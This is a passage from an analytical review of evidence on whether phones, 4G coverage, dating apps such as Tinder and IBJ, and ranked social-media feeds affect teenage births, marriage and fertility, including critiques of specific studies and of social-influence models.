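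Terrain may also affect births in ways unrelated to networks. Rugged counties are poorer, and when the researchers adjust for income, the estimate shrinks by about 65%, so that full coverage would lower the teenage birth rate by about 29%. They prefer to leave income out, because networks can raise local incomes and adjusting for income would remove part of the real effect. But they acknowledge that mountains kept these counties poor long before mobile phones existed. Adjusting for religion and voting makes little difference, which counts in favour of the result.

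The same method gives an impossible result for teenage suicide. It implies that each additional 10 percentage points of 4G coverage raises the suicide rate by 3 deaths per 100,000, compared with an average of 13.9. A county with an average suicide rate and average coverage of 50% would therefore have had a rate below zero without 4G. This suggests that the terrain-based estimate also reflects other differences between counties, which is a reason to distrust the estimate for births too.

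Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also follow each county from year to year. When 4G coverage rose by 10 percentage points, the teenage birth rate fell by 0.07% over the next four years. At that rate, full coverage would lower the teenage birth rate by only 0.7%, compared with 62% in their terrain-based estimate. Even this small effect disappears once they allow for different birth-rate trends in dense and sparse counties.

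They argue that this adjustment removes most of the useful information, because 4G reached cities first. They also argue that the two methods measure different effects. A four-year effect could be smaller than a long-run one, but the coefficients differ by a factor of about 140, which is too much to be convincingly explained this way. The year-by-year results also offer no clear evidence that births in a county fell because 4G arrived.

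### England and other countries

The researchers then repeat the year-by-year analysis with English data. Conceptions among girls under 18 fell by 1.3% a year between 1998 and 2007 and by 8.9% a year between 2007 and 2020, much like the American teenage birth rate. Contraception was already free in England, so changes in American insurance are unlikely to be the main cause of the shared decline.

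The link with mobile networks is much weaker. Although Hudson and Moscoso Boedo refer to England and Wales, their local data cover 294 areas in England only. They date the start of 4G there to 2013, six years after conceptions began to fall faster. Coverage figures exist only from 2017, when the average was already 87%. For the earlier years, they assume that coverage in each area rose in a straight line from zero in 2013, so most of the growth in coverage that they analyse is assumed rather than measured.

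A 10-point increase in coverage is estimated to have lowered conceptions by about 5.7% over four years, but two of the four yearly estimates have the opposite sign. The total is also about 80 times the American estimate from the same method, so it hardly counts as a replication. Areas with more 4G in 2017 tended to see larger declines between 2007 and 2020, but the correlation is only −0.195, so coverage accounts for about 4% of the variation between areas.

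Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite research by Donati and colleagues, who linked the spread of 3G in Italy to more mental-health visits by adolescents and greater use of antidepressants. This research concerns young people's mental health, not births. Such effects might eventually influence whether people find partners and have children, but that would need separate evidence.

### Time with friends, sex and contraception

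Time diaries show clearly that young Americans now spend less time together. In the American Time Use Survey, people account for everything they did on the previous day. Among 15- to 19-year-olds, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo find that in-person socialising fell from 68 to 38 minutes a day between 2003 and 2019, while leisure on computers rose from 22 to 96 minutes. Myers and Hooper use a broader measure, which counts any time with a friend outside work and class:

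| Age | Minutes a day with friends, 2003 | Minutes a day with friends, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 141 | 43 |
| 20–24 | 107 | 49 |
| 25–29 | 65 | 34 |

It is less clear that phones caused the decline in socialising. Between 2003 and 2019, television viewing among 15- to 19-year-olds fell by 80 minutes a day, while computer leisure rose by 74 minutes. Teenagers may largely have exchanged one screen for another, in which case the decline needs a different explanation. Dowd also notes that time with friends hardly changed nationally between 2007 and 2011, although the iPhone is supposed to have been reducing births in those years by keeping people apart.

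Hudson and Moscoso Boedo report a correlation of 0.97 between teenagers' socialising time and the teenage birth rate from year to year. This is weak evidence because any two things that fell steadily over the same two decades would be strongly correlated. Myers and Hooper used a better test, linking the diaries to AT&T coverage. They estimated that coverage reduced time with friends by 20.5% among 15- to 19-year-olds, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time.

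Better contraception may explain more of the fall in teenage births than less socialising does. In the National Survey of Family Growth, the share of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month was 24% in 2002 and 25% in 2017–2019. The share who had used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% to 94%. Dowd cites Lindberg and colleagues, who found that contraception contributed more than reduced sexual activity to the fall in teenage births between 2007 and 2012.

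In a survey of high-school students, by contrast, the share who had ever had sex fell from 47.8% in 2007 to 38.4% in 2019. Myers and Hooper consider the household survey more reliable, partly because many schools stopped taking part in the student survey. They agree that phones could have lowered births by spreading information about contraception, but the household survey provides little evidence that teenagers had fewer babies because they had less sex.

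Pregnancies among 15- to 17-year-olds fell by 70% between 2007 and 2020, while the share ending in abortion stayed at about 30%. It is unclear from these data whether girls were having less sex, using more contraception or both. Among women aged 25 to 29, however, the share who had had sex in the past month fell from 75% to 61%, so it is more plausible that people at those ages are spending less intimate time together.

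### Marriage and later births

In *Wide and Shallow*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo apply the terrain method to marriage among women born between 1985 and 1995. The oldest turned 25 before 4G arrived, while the youngest had it throughout their early twenties. The researchers test whether marriage declined more between the older and younger women in flat counties, where coverage grew sooner, than in rugged ones. They estimate that full 4G coverage between the ages of 18 and 25 lowers the share of women who have ever married by 34 percentage points.

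An effect of 34 points seems far too large. Among all Americans aged 25 to 44, the share who were married fell by 10 points between 2003 and 2024, from 64% to 54%, and 4G cannot have been the only reason. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because some people in this age range were over 25 when 4G arrived.

The estimate changes little when the researchers adjust for opioid prescriptions, leave out Appalachia or allow for differences in education. It is no longer statistically significant when they also adjust for county poverty rates in 2000. It is also not significant in a stricter test that accounts for the study having only 11 birth years to compare, where the estimate is about a quarter of its standard error.

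Hudson and Moscoso Boedo respond with simulations that include a true effect of the same size. Their method recovers the effect, but the stricter test still finds too little usable variation between birth years, because 4G spread so suddenly. This is a fair reason not to treat the failed test as proof that the estimate is wrong, but the test still doesn't support the estimate. The simulations also assume that terrain affects marriage only through 4G, which is the main point in doubt.

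Their evidence on births after the teenage years is even weaker. Public data identify only about 520 mostly metropolitan counties, where terrain barely predicts coverage, so the researchers rely on ordinary correlations with fixed broadband. Women who had more broadband in their county between ages 18 and 25 had slightly fewer births in their twenties. But more broadband between ages 25 and 32 was associated with significantly more births at ages 25 to 29, which suggests that the results partly reflect differences between counties.

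These studies can't show how much of any effect was a delay. The youngest women in the marriage study only turned 31 in 2026, and many may still marry. The iPhone study ends in 2011, when women who were teenagers at the launch were still in their late teens or early twenties.

National figures suggest that part of the fall in fertility comes from women having children later. Women born in 1990 had an average of 1.62 children by age 33, and Hudson and Moscoso Boedo calculate that they would have about 0.38 more at 2023 birth rates, for a total of 2.0. Women born in 1975 had 2.16. The projected drop in completed family size is about 7%, compared with a 22% fall in the general fertility rate.

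### Phones before and after ranked feeds

None of this research measures the effect of ranking. The iPhone study ends before most ranked mobile feeds existed. Instagram launched in October 2010, so babies conceived after its launch were born from about July 2011. For most of the study period, an iPhone mainly offered calls, messages, email, maps, a web browser and simple apps. Any effect on births would have come from having the phone and what people could look up on it, rather than from software choosing what they saw.

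The 4G data run until 2019, when ranked feeds were common, but they cover everything people did with a mobile connection, from messaging to watching films. Terrain affected how easily people could get online but not how platforms ordered posts, and people without 4G could open the same feeds over Wi-Fi. Even if the estimates were reliable, they would not show how ranking affects births, because they cannot separate the effect of a feed full of happy families from that of a feed that never shows a child.

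## Dating apps and ranked feeds: the direct evidence

Dating apps are the recommender systems most directly connected to family formation, because they rank possible partners. *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) reports that by 2021, more than 40% of new heterosexual couples in the United States had met online. But the best studies of dating platforms measure sex, matches and engagements, and the large experiments on social media feeds mostly measure political attitudes. No published experiment on a ranked feed appears to have measured marriages or births.

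### Tinder on American campuses

Tinder arrived on the iPhone in September 2012, introduced swiping in May 2013 and reached Android phones that July. From then on, almost any student with a smartphone could download it, so researchers can't compare campuses with and without access. But the company recruited its first users mainly through fraternities and sororities, the social clubs of American colleges. Its representative at Tufts University held parties that guests could enter only after downloading the app. He estimated in 2013 that 80% of fraternity and sorority members at Tufts used Tinder, compared with 40% of all undergraduates.

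Büyükeren and colleagues compared club members with other students at the same college in the same semester, before and after the summer of 2013. Their data come from a health survey with about 1.1 million responses from full-time undergraduates between 2008 and 2019, of whom 11% were club members. Sexual activity in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the launch.

| Outcome | Average, all students | Change among club members relative to others | 95% margin of error |
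|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.49 | +0.22 | +0.17 to +0.28 |
| Had sex in the past 30 days | 52.0% | +2.9 points | +2.1 to +3.7 |
| In a relationship | 47.3% | +0.4 points | −0.4 to +1.2 |
| Living with a partner | 11.4% | −0.3 points | −0.7 to +0.1 |

Tinder seems to have led to more casual sex among students without changing how many had a steady partner. The number of sexual partners they reported rose by about 15% of the average. Exaggeration is unlikely to explain this, because reports of chlamydia and sexual assault also rose.

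These figures understate the effect on people who took up the app because of the campaign, since many club members never used it and many other students did. One representative guessed that the gap in use between the two groups at Tufts was 40 percentage points. If it was the same everywhere, each estimate should be multiplied by 2.5. The share living with a partner would then fall by 0.8 points, with a margin from a 1.7-point fall to a 0.2-point rise, so a modest fall is possible.

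In the same study, Büyükeren and colleagues also compared whole colleges and got a different result. They expected Tinder to have spread further among all students at colleges where more students belonged to clubs. Students at these colleges became more likely to live with a partner after 2013. The researchers calculate that moving a college from the 25th percentile of Tinder use to the median raised the share of students living with a partner by 2.1 percentage points, almost a fifth of the average.

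Both results could be right. The first method subtracts any effect that members and non-members share, and members may be slower to move in with a partner if they live in a club's house. But the college-level figure looks too large. It is based on a difference in daily Tinder use of only 0.285 percentage points, so it implies about seven more students living with a partner for each additional person using the app on a given day. That ratio is more plausible given that many more people use Tinder over a year than on any one day. Still, colleges with many fraternities may have changed in other ways after 2013. The finding of no effect on relationships is more reliable, but it applies to a minority of students.

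The survey provides little evidence about marriage or births, since the median respondent was 20. Antler, Bird and Fershtman, whose theoretical work guided the study, predict that easier search leads people to spend less time with each partner and to date more people before they marry. That would delay marriage and some births without necessarily reducing the number of people who ever marry. An earlier conference abstract by Xiong, Makarin and Buyukeren (2023), also titled *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, listed more unplanned pregnancies among the app's effects. If that result is sound, it suggests more births at young ages or more abortions.

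All of this evidence concerns access to Tinder as a whole. A student who joined got a large pool of nearby strangers, a way to find out when attraction was mutual, and the app's ordering of profiles. The study cannot show how much the ordering mattered.

### Whether apps pair people by education

Adserà's concern that matching systems will pair graduates with graduates even more than before has some basis in users' preferences. Research cited by Büyükeren and colleagues finds that women on dating sites tend to prefer more educated partners, while men do not seem to care much. They also cite Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, who estimated the preferences of 6,000 online daters and computed which pairs would form if nobody could do better by switching. The actual matches were similar to the computed ones. A system that learns from users' past choices will tend to reproduce these preferences, but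 users might choose similar partners without it.

The best data on couples come from IBJ, a Japanese matchmaking company that checks its members' education, age and income against official documents. Otani (2026), in *Happy Birthday?*, reports that couples who met through IBJ were older and better educated than Japanese couples in general. Testing whether the partners were also more alike requires adjusting for the mix of people who join. Suppose 60% of the men and 60% of the women on a platform are graduates. Random pairing would produce two-graduate couples 36% of the time. If the real share is 45%, such couples are 1.25 times as common as under random pairing, and this ratio can be compared with the national one. By this kind of measure, IBJ couples sorted by age and education in broadly the same way as couples in nationally representative data.

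IBJ, a large platform on which members can filter by education, does not seem to have produced unusually strong sorting. But it also employs counsellors and charges substantial fees, so its members may choose partners differently from people on a free app. A comparison with national data also cannot isolate the algorithm's effect. That would require giving similar users different rankings and comparing the resulting couples.

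### Changing what members see

IBJ also provides the closest thing to a measurement of how a platform's design affects marriage. Engagements across its services were equivalent to about 3.4% of Japanese marriages in 2024. The company records every step from the first meeting request to the engagement. A member who likes a profile requests a formal meeting. If both people want to continue, they begin a trial period in which they may date others, then an exclusive relationship, and then get engaged.

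IBJ shows each member's age in whole years and updates it automatically on the birthday, when nothing else on the verified profile changes. Otani compared the applications that members received shortly before and shortly after the birthday, and followed them through to engagement. The new age matters partly because members filter searches by age. When a woman turns 35, a man with an upper limit of 34 can no longer find her in his search, while a man with a lower limit of 35 now can. Across the platform, stated age limits rule out about a quarter of the active members a person might otherwise meet.

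After a birthday, women in their thirties received no fewer applications overall, but more of them came from older men and fewer led to engagement. The number of resulting engagements fell at nine of the ten ages from 31 to 40. Five of the falls exceeded 10%, and the largest, at 35, was about 22%. Most of the loss came before couples met. The number of meetings per application fell by about 17%, while couples who did meet were as likely as before to continue. Otani calculates that if the displayed age had stayed the same, applications to women in their thirties would have produced 12.9% more engagements, and applications to men in their thirties 6.7% fewer.

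The study does not show that hiding birthdays would raise marriages by anything like 12.9%. A man who passes over a woman because she has just turned 35 may become engaged to another member instead, and a comparison of the same woman before and after her birthday does not count that engagement. Some women may also respond to the birthday, for example by turning down more of the older men who now apply. The shift towards older applicants accounts for only 22% of the fall in the share of applications that led to trial dating, which leaves much of the mechanism unexplained. The study gives good reason to think that a small change in what a platform displays can alter who becomes engaged to whom, but it is less certain whether it changes how many people marry. The change was also to a label and to filters that members set themselves, rather than to the ranking.

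Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, did change a ranking, on the Japanese dating app CoupLink. The app's existing system estimated the chance of a match between a man and a woman by multiplying four predicted probabilities:

chance of a match = P(he logs in) × P(he likes her) × P(she logs in) × P(she likes him back)

It then showed each man the women with the highest scores. But a few women who log in often and return many likes appear near the top of every man's list. They collect more matches than they can pursue, while other women get few.

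To measure the waste, Sekiya and colleagues assumed that a woman can pursue only one match a day. If she gets μ matches a day on average, the chance that she gets at least one is 1 − e^(−μ). Ten women who each average one match a day would together have 6.3 useful matches (10 × 0.63), but if all ten matches went to one woman, only one would be useful. Their new ranking therefore limits the expected number of likes or matches that the system sends to any one person.

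They introduced it in Kanto, Japan's most populous region, and used Kansai and Tokai for comparison. Over the two weeks after each recommendation, men sent more likes and women received more. But the effect on women's chance of a match was close to zero, and the effect on messaging was negative. Sekiya and colleagues attribute this to the most heavily recommended 0.1% of cases, in which women had attracted many likes that seldom led to conversation. When those cases were excluded, the chance of a match rose significantly.

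That explanation is reasonable, but results that appear only after removing part of the data should be treated with caution, especially when the new ranking was designed to change that part. Only one region was treated, so local events could also have affected the results. The "dates" in this study are mutual likes, which are several steps short of a relationship. The experiment therefore shows that ranking changes who gets attention on a dating app, but not that it changes who forms a couple.

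### Do apps profit from keeping people single?

If a dating app charges $20 a month and loses customers when they find a partner, it earns $100 from a user who succeeds after five months and $200 from one who succeeds after ten. The company therefore has a reason to prefer slow success, as long as users don't give up or warn their friends away. A matchmaker paid only when clients get engaged would have a reason to match them quickly.

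However, having an incentive does not show that a company acts on it. To establish the claim, one would need internal tests or documents showing that a company knew of a ranking that produced more couples who stayed together and rejected it because it earned less. A weaker test would compare apps that charge in different ways, or a single app before and after it changed how it charged.

*Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (2019) models a dating site that serves its own interest and compares the benefit to users with what the best possible matching would give them. If the best matching is worth 100 to users and the selfish one 60, the "price of anarchy" is 100 divided by 60, or about 1.7. The paper proves limits on this ratio that do not depend on the number of users, so the ratio cannot grow indefinitely as a site gets larger. It also compares a selfish algorithm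 with an optimal one in a laboratory market with human participants, and draws an optimistic conclusion about how much damage self-interest does. But the modelled site is hypothetical, and the paper did not test any real company's algorithm.

The same paper cites evidence that couples who met online were less likely to marry than couples who met offline, but that marriages between people who met online were slightly less likely to break up. Neither finding is much evidence of what the apps are designed to do, because people who look for partners online differ from those who don't.

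The Tinder results count against the strong claim that the app kept many people single. If it had, the share of club members in a relationship should have fallen, but the estimate rules out a fall of more than about 0.4 percentage points. The results are still compatible with the weaker claim that Tinder could have produced more couples with a different ranking but had no reason to try.

A dating company may reduce its users' chances of finding a partner without meaning to. CoupLink's old system sent too many men to the same women because its designers had ranked each pair separately and ignored congestion, so users lost potential partners. The company also let researchers replace the system, which suggests it wasn't trying to keep matches scarce. But mutual likes keep people on an app and marriages take them off it, so a company that wants more mutual likes does not necessarily want more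 marriages.

### Experiments that remove or reorder a feed

Randomised experiments on social media feeds have measured how people spend their time and what they think.

The clearest result on how people spend their time comes from a Facebook deactivation trial by Allcott and colleagues, which had about 1,700 American participants and took place before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it watching television alone and some seeing family and friends. Participants who deactivated lost messages, groups and event invitations as well as the feed, so the trial can't isolate the feed's effect.

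Changing the ranking has had a far smaller effect on time spent on the platforms. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The rankings were designed to reduce political hostility rather than screen time, and the software worked only on desktop computers, so a ranking built to hold people's attention on their phones could have a larger effect.

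Almost all the evidence on attitudes is about politics. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of a ranked one. These users saw noticeably different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not detectably change. Related experiments that limited reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also produced no detectable change in attitudes. At first, these results looked like good evidence that ranking had little influence on what people think.

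Three later experiments complicate that conclusion, and none needed a platform's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find hostile political posts on X and move them up or down as people browsed. They removed no posts, and participants could not tell that the order had changed, according to Northeastern University. Stray and colleagues applied a similar technique with a larger sample. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, instead paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one.

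| Experiment | Users | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 10 days | Hostile political posts moved down or up | About 2 points warmer or cooler towards the other party, on a scale of 100 |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | More constructive or informative posts, by five methods | Gap in warmth between own and other party about 1.5 points smaller |
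| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Chronological feed replaced by X's ranked feed | Views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | X's ranked feed replaced by chronological feed | No detectable change |

These effects are small but not trivial. Stray and colleagues note that the gap in warmth between the parties has widened by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so a change of 1.5 points would reverse two or three years of that trend. The effect on their full index of polarisation was 0.03 standard deviations. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy with the other side.

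The opposite results for switching the ranking on and off are the most useful finding for questions about family life. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after the ranking is switched off. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. If the same happens with content about family life, someone whom the ranked feed led to follow a dozen accounts about the misery of parenthood would still see their posts in a chronological feed. An experiment that only switches the ranking off, as Meta's did in 2020, would then miss the ranked feed's earlier influence.

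Only 24% of people had chosen the chronological feed, and they may respond differently from everyone else. The comparison also reflects more than a change in order, because the ranked feed adds posts from accounts that a user does not follow.

X's ranking shifted opinions about two topics then in the news, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but not which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. The wish to have children is probably closer to party loyalty than to an opinion about current news, since it forms over many years and has a lot to do with a person's own family and circumstances. If so, a few weeks of different posts should have little effect on it. This is an inference from political attitudes, however, and none of these experiments varied how much people saw of babies, weddings or divorces.

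### Posts about marriage and children

Research on family content in feeds comes largely from China, where the government is worried about low birth rates and young people often discuss marriage and children online. Much of it relies on surveys of which media people use and whether they want children. In one student survey, covered in The China Project's *Professor slammed after suggesting social media will make China childless*, heavy internet users had less desire for marriage and children. Regular users of Weibo, a platform similar to X, had more negative views than others. The professor behind the survey drew public criticism for attributing these differences to the platforms.

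The critics had a point, since students who don't want to marry may enjoy different sites from those who do and may have more time to spend on them. When asked why they didn't want to marry, the men mostly mentioned money and the women mostly mentioned their careers. Social media could have made those concerns more vivid, but a survey taken at one point in time cannot separate that effect from the effect of the concerns themselves.

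In *Who gets blamed?*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a post's slant affects its spread, using 6,405 Weibo posts on women's marriage and fertility from early 2023 and 97,090 chains of reposts. Such data can show what circulates, but repost counts don't separate people's choice to share a post from the platform's role in showing it to them. A large number of gloomy posts about motherhood may therefore reflect what mothers want to talk about as much as what an algorithm promotes.

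Researchers can solve part of this problem by choosing at random what each person reads. Typically, participants see positive or negative messages about parenthood, or angry or calm comments on a celebrity's divorce, and then answer questions about marriage and children. These experiments can detect an immediate change in answers, but they tend to be small. They also usually involve a single sitting in which everyone pays attention, whereas in a feed the same post would compete with hundreds of others. Participants can often guess what the researcher is looking for. Because the researcher picks the posts, any effect comes from their content rather than from how a feed ranks them.

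A larger test is planned on a Chinese matchmaking platform. *Wage information and Fertility Intentions* (2026) is a registered field experiment, scheduled to run until February 2027, on what affects how many children people looking for a partner intend to have. Its companion, *Wage information and preference for potential partner's fertility intentions* (2026), will give participants facts about changes in couples' hourly wages and study how much they care about a partner's plans for children. Both trials improve on a classroom survey by reaching people while they are choosing a partner, but they provide information rather than alter a ranking, and both are about intentions.

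### From intentions to births

People who say they plan to have a child in the next few years are much more likely to have one than people who say they don't. Many who plan a child still postpone because they separate, lose a job or have trouble conceiving. A concrete plan also predicts births better than a stated ideal family size.

Even if people who intend to have a child are much more likely to have one, we can't infer how many births will follow when posts change somebody's stated intention. Suppose that 40% of people who intend to have a child have one within three years, compared with 5% of everyone else, and that cheerful posts move 4 people in every 100 from "no" to "yes". If those four become as likely to have a child as others who said yes, their chance rises from 5% to 40%, and there will be 1.4 more births per 100 people (4 × 0.35). If they were only in a good mood, and their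 chance rises from 5% to 10%, there will be 0.2 more (4 × 0.05). The survey answers are identical in both cases, but the effect on births differs by a factor of seven.

Stated wishes and behaviour can also change independently. The African radio campaigns changed contraceptive use but not the number of children people wanted, while the Pope's 1991 visit to Brazil changed intentions but affected only the timing of births. An experiment that measures only intentions could therefore miss a real effect on births or suggest one that doesn't last. A change in stated intentions an hour after reading some posts should count as weak evidence that births would change, and as almost no evidence about completed family size.

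The experiments on live feeds do not fill this gap, because they measured attitudes, well-being, time spent and accounts followed, and even the longest ended before a baby conceived during it would normally have been born. Students who were 20 when Tinder took off are now about 33, an age at which many Americans have married and had children. But the Tinder data can't show whether these students did, because the survey was anonymous and questioned different students each time. The engagements recorded by IBJ, which followed a change in a displayed age, are the closest any of this research comes to family formation.

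## Models of how small influences grow or fade

Without feed experiments that count births, estimates of how ranking affects family life must rest partly on theory. Suppose that a change in ranking lowers the yearly chance of having a child by 2% among the people it influences directly. Their friends may follow their example, which would make the total effect larger, or the influence may wear off within months. Economists and demographers have modeled both possibilities. Many of the numbers in their models are assumptions, so the models are most useful for working out what would have to be true for a small influence to become a large one.

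### The social multiplier

The simplest model has two numbers. The direct effect, *d*, is how much people would change if nobody influenced anybody else. The fraction *b* is how much of the average change around them people copy. The total change is then

total = *d* + *b* × total, which gives total = *d* / (1 − *b*)

If *d* is 2% and *b* is 0.3, births fall by 2% at first, by another 0.6% as people respond to those around them, then by 0.18%, and so on. The total fall is 2.86%, or 1.43 times the direct effect. This ratio is called the social multiplier, and it would be 2 if *b* were 0.5.

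An experiment that randomizes users within a platform can miss the effect of copying, because both groups copy. Suppose a platform changes the ranking for a random half of its users, and this directly lowers births among them by 2%. The average direct effect across all users is 1%, which copying raises to 1.43%. Everyone copies 0.3 of that average change, or 0.43%, so births fall by 2.43% in one half and 0.43% in the other. The platform would measure a difference of 2%, although changing the ranking for everybody would lower births by 2.86%. A study that compares whole towns, such as the one on Globo in Brazil, already includes the copying within each town, so applying the multiplier to its estimate would count that copying twice.

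Demographers took up social influence because economic conditions alone did not explain when birth rates began to fall. Durlauf and Walker (2001), in *Social Interactions and Fertility Transitions*, describe research by John Bongaarts and Susan Watkins on 62 developing countries between 1960 and 1990. A country's level of development was a poor predictor of when its birth rate would start to fall. In Europe, birth rates in neighbouring provinces with a common language had tended to change together, largely regardless of how developed the provinces were. One possible reason is that women learn from each other. In *Fertility and Social Interaction*, the demographer Hans-Peter Kohler modelled women who judge contraceptives by talking to friends who use them, while allowing that what suits a friend may not suit them.

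### How much people copy each other

Neighbours can behave alike without copying each other. They may face the same rents and job market, or live near each other because they were already similar. Durlauf and Walker give the example of a programme that hands out free contraceptives. The programme has a multiplier effect if a woman becomes more likely to use contraceptives because her neighbours do, but not if births fall only because contraceptives are now free.

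*Low Fertility Around the World* (Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum, 2026) reviews studies that try to separate these explanations, several of them on immigrants' families. Among American women whose parents were born abroad, those whose father's country had a total fertility rate one child higher went on to have about 0.2 more children. A German study of immigrants found 0.5 more children. Another German study, which compared only people from the same country at different times, found 0.15, about half its estimate without that restriction. These figures measure what families bring from another country, not how people respond when their friends change, so they are not estimates of *b*. If they were, the multiplier would lie between 1.18 and 2.

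When China's government imposed birth quotas in the 1970s, births also fell among ethnic minorities who were exempt, according to research by Rossi and Xiao described in *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility* (Mahler, Tertilt and Yum, 2025). The minorities may have copied the new norm, or they may have had fewer children in order to educate each one better, because their children would compete for jobs with better-educated children from smaller families.

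Social influence can make people more or less likely to have children. Mahler and colleagues cite workplace research in which a coworker's baby made some people more likely to have one themselves, but worries about careers had the opposite effect. In a 2014 study of Americans, Nicoletta Balbo and Nicola Barban found that a woman's chance of becoming a mother rose after a friend had a child, peaked about two years later and then declined. The friend's child may have affected the timing of motherhood more than whether women had children at all.

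So *b* is probably above zero in many settings, but nobody has measured it for a whole country, and 0.3 is only an illustration. A multiplier between 1 and 1.5 seems a reasonable working assumption. It would turn a 2% effect into at most 3%.

People respond to what they believe others are doing. Durlauf and Walker cite evidence that perceptions of other people's use of birth control matter more than their actual use. A feed that made childlessness look more common could therefore lower births before anyone's friends changed their behavior. If *b* is 0.3 and a feed leads people to believe that births around them have fallen by 10% when they haven't, births would fall by 3% in the first round. Whether feeds distort perceptions of family size by that much is unknown.

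### A model with a tipping point

The formula breaks down if *b* reaches 1, because each round of copying is then at least as large as the last. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo built their account of falling teenage births on this possibility. In their model, each teenager spends free time either with friends in person or on a phone, and both options are better when more friends choose them. With the values they use to illustrate the model, the payoffs are

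in person: (1 − *m*) + taste for meeting in person

on the phone: 1.5 + 2*m* − *p*

where *m* is the share of teenagers on phones and *p* is the price of a phone, adjusted for quality. A teenager chooses the phone if his or her taste for meeting in person is below 0.5 − *p* + 3*m*. The share on phones therefore has to satisfy

*m* = *F*(0.5 − *p* + 3*m*), with *F*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*/0.30))

*F* is a logistic distribution centred on zero, and gives the share of teenagers whose taste is below *x*. The number 0.30 is its scale, which measures how much tastes differ. At some prices, three values of *m* solve the equation:

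| Price *p* | Mostly in person | Tipping point | Mostly on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.7% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 1.6 | 3.5% | 26% | 99.8% |
| 1.5 | 6.2% | 18.5% | 99.9% |
| 1.4 | none | none | 99.9% |

The middle solution is unstable. At a price of 1.5, for example, a group with 15% of its members on phones would drift back to 6.2%, while a group with 20% would move almost entirely to phones.

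Suppose the share on phones, *m*, rises by one percentage point. This draws in a further 3 × *m*(1 − *m*) / 0.30 points, or 10*m*(1 − *m*), which corresponds to *b*. The in-person outcome disappears when this reaches 1, at *m* = 0.113, where the equation gives a price of about 1.46. Just above this price, about 11% of teenagers are on phones. Just below it, each newcomer attracts more than one other, and the share jumps to 99.9%. The price would have to rise above 2.54 to reverse the jump. Taking the phone away from one teenager would achieve little, since nearly everyone else would still be on theirs.

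The jump occurs only if the pull of friends is strong compared with the differences in people's tastes. If the scale of those differences were 0.75 or more instead of 0.30, *b* would never exceed 1, and the share on phones would rise smoothly as the price fell. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo did not estimate these values from data. They also assume that everyone belongs to one network and chooses only one way to socialise. If thousands of schools and friendship groups each tipped at a different time, the national figures would change gradually.

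The national figures changed more gradually than the model implies. In the model, conceptions are proportional to the share of teenagers who meet in person, so with these values they should fall by more than 99% almost at once. In-person socialising among American teenagers fell by 44% over 16 years, and the teenage birth rate fell by 71% over 17. The researchers expect the effects to build up as new age groups grow up with phones, but their equations don't include this delay. They also place the tipping point at the moment when half of teenagers owned a mobile phone, but the equations don't put it there at every price. The model shows that a smooth fall in prices could produce a sudden change in social life, but not that this happened in 2007.

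In this model, a more engaging feed would have the same effect as a cheaper phone. At a price of 1.5, an improvement worth 0.05 would move the whole group onto phones. At 2.0, the same improvement would raise the share on phones only from 0.7% to 0.9%. Once nearly everyone had switched, making the feed slightly worse would change almost nothing. If social life worked this way, the effect of a ranking change would depend heavily on when the platform made it.

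### Shallow and deep ties

Adults who want children usually need a lasting relationship first, and that takes time to build. This is the idea behind the other model by Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, in *Wide and Shallow*. People divide their free time between close relationships and everything else, including television, phones and keeping up with many casual contacts. The depth of a person's relationships, *D*, changes each year according to

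*D* this year = 0.85 × *D* last year + time invested this year

A relationship that gets no time loses half its depth in just over four years. The chance of a birth is 1 − e^(−*D*/10), where *D* is depth, so each additional unit of depth raises the chance by less. As phones become cheaper and better, other leisure becomes more enjoyable, and people put less time into close relationships.

In the version fitted to American data, average depth falls from 4.06 in 2007 to 3.18 in 2024, and the chance of a birth falls with it, from 0.33 to 0.27. These are not realistic yearly probabilities, so the researchers multiply them by 3.93 to get the number of children living with the average adult aged 25 to 44. That number falls from about 1.31 to 1.06, almost exactly as in the survey data.

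Hudson and Moscoso Boedo chose five of the model's values to match six figures, including the numbers of children in 2007 and 2024, so this close fit does not test the theory. The other four figures were shares of free time, with watching television counted as "digital" time.

Another run of the model estimated how much phones contributed to the decline in children per adult by holding the price of phones relative to wages at its 2007 level. In that run, children per adult fell to 1.167 in 2024 instead of 1.062. The difference of 0.105 is 43% of the actual decline of 0.241.

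The model attributes the whole decline to phones by assumption. The only thing that changes over time is the price of phones relative to wages, and the model includes no other causes, such as housing costs, careers or contraception. The 43% is the part of the decline due to price changes after 2007. The number of children still falls in the frozen version because relationships go on weakening after the price cuts made before 2007. The paper's introduction reads as if other things caused the remaining 57%, but the model doesn't support that reading. If the model is right, the proposed mechanism could be large enough to matter, but this is not evidence that the mechanism operated.

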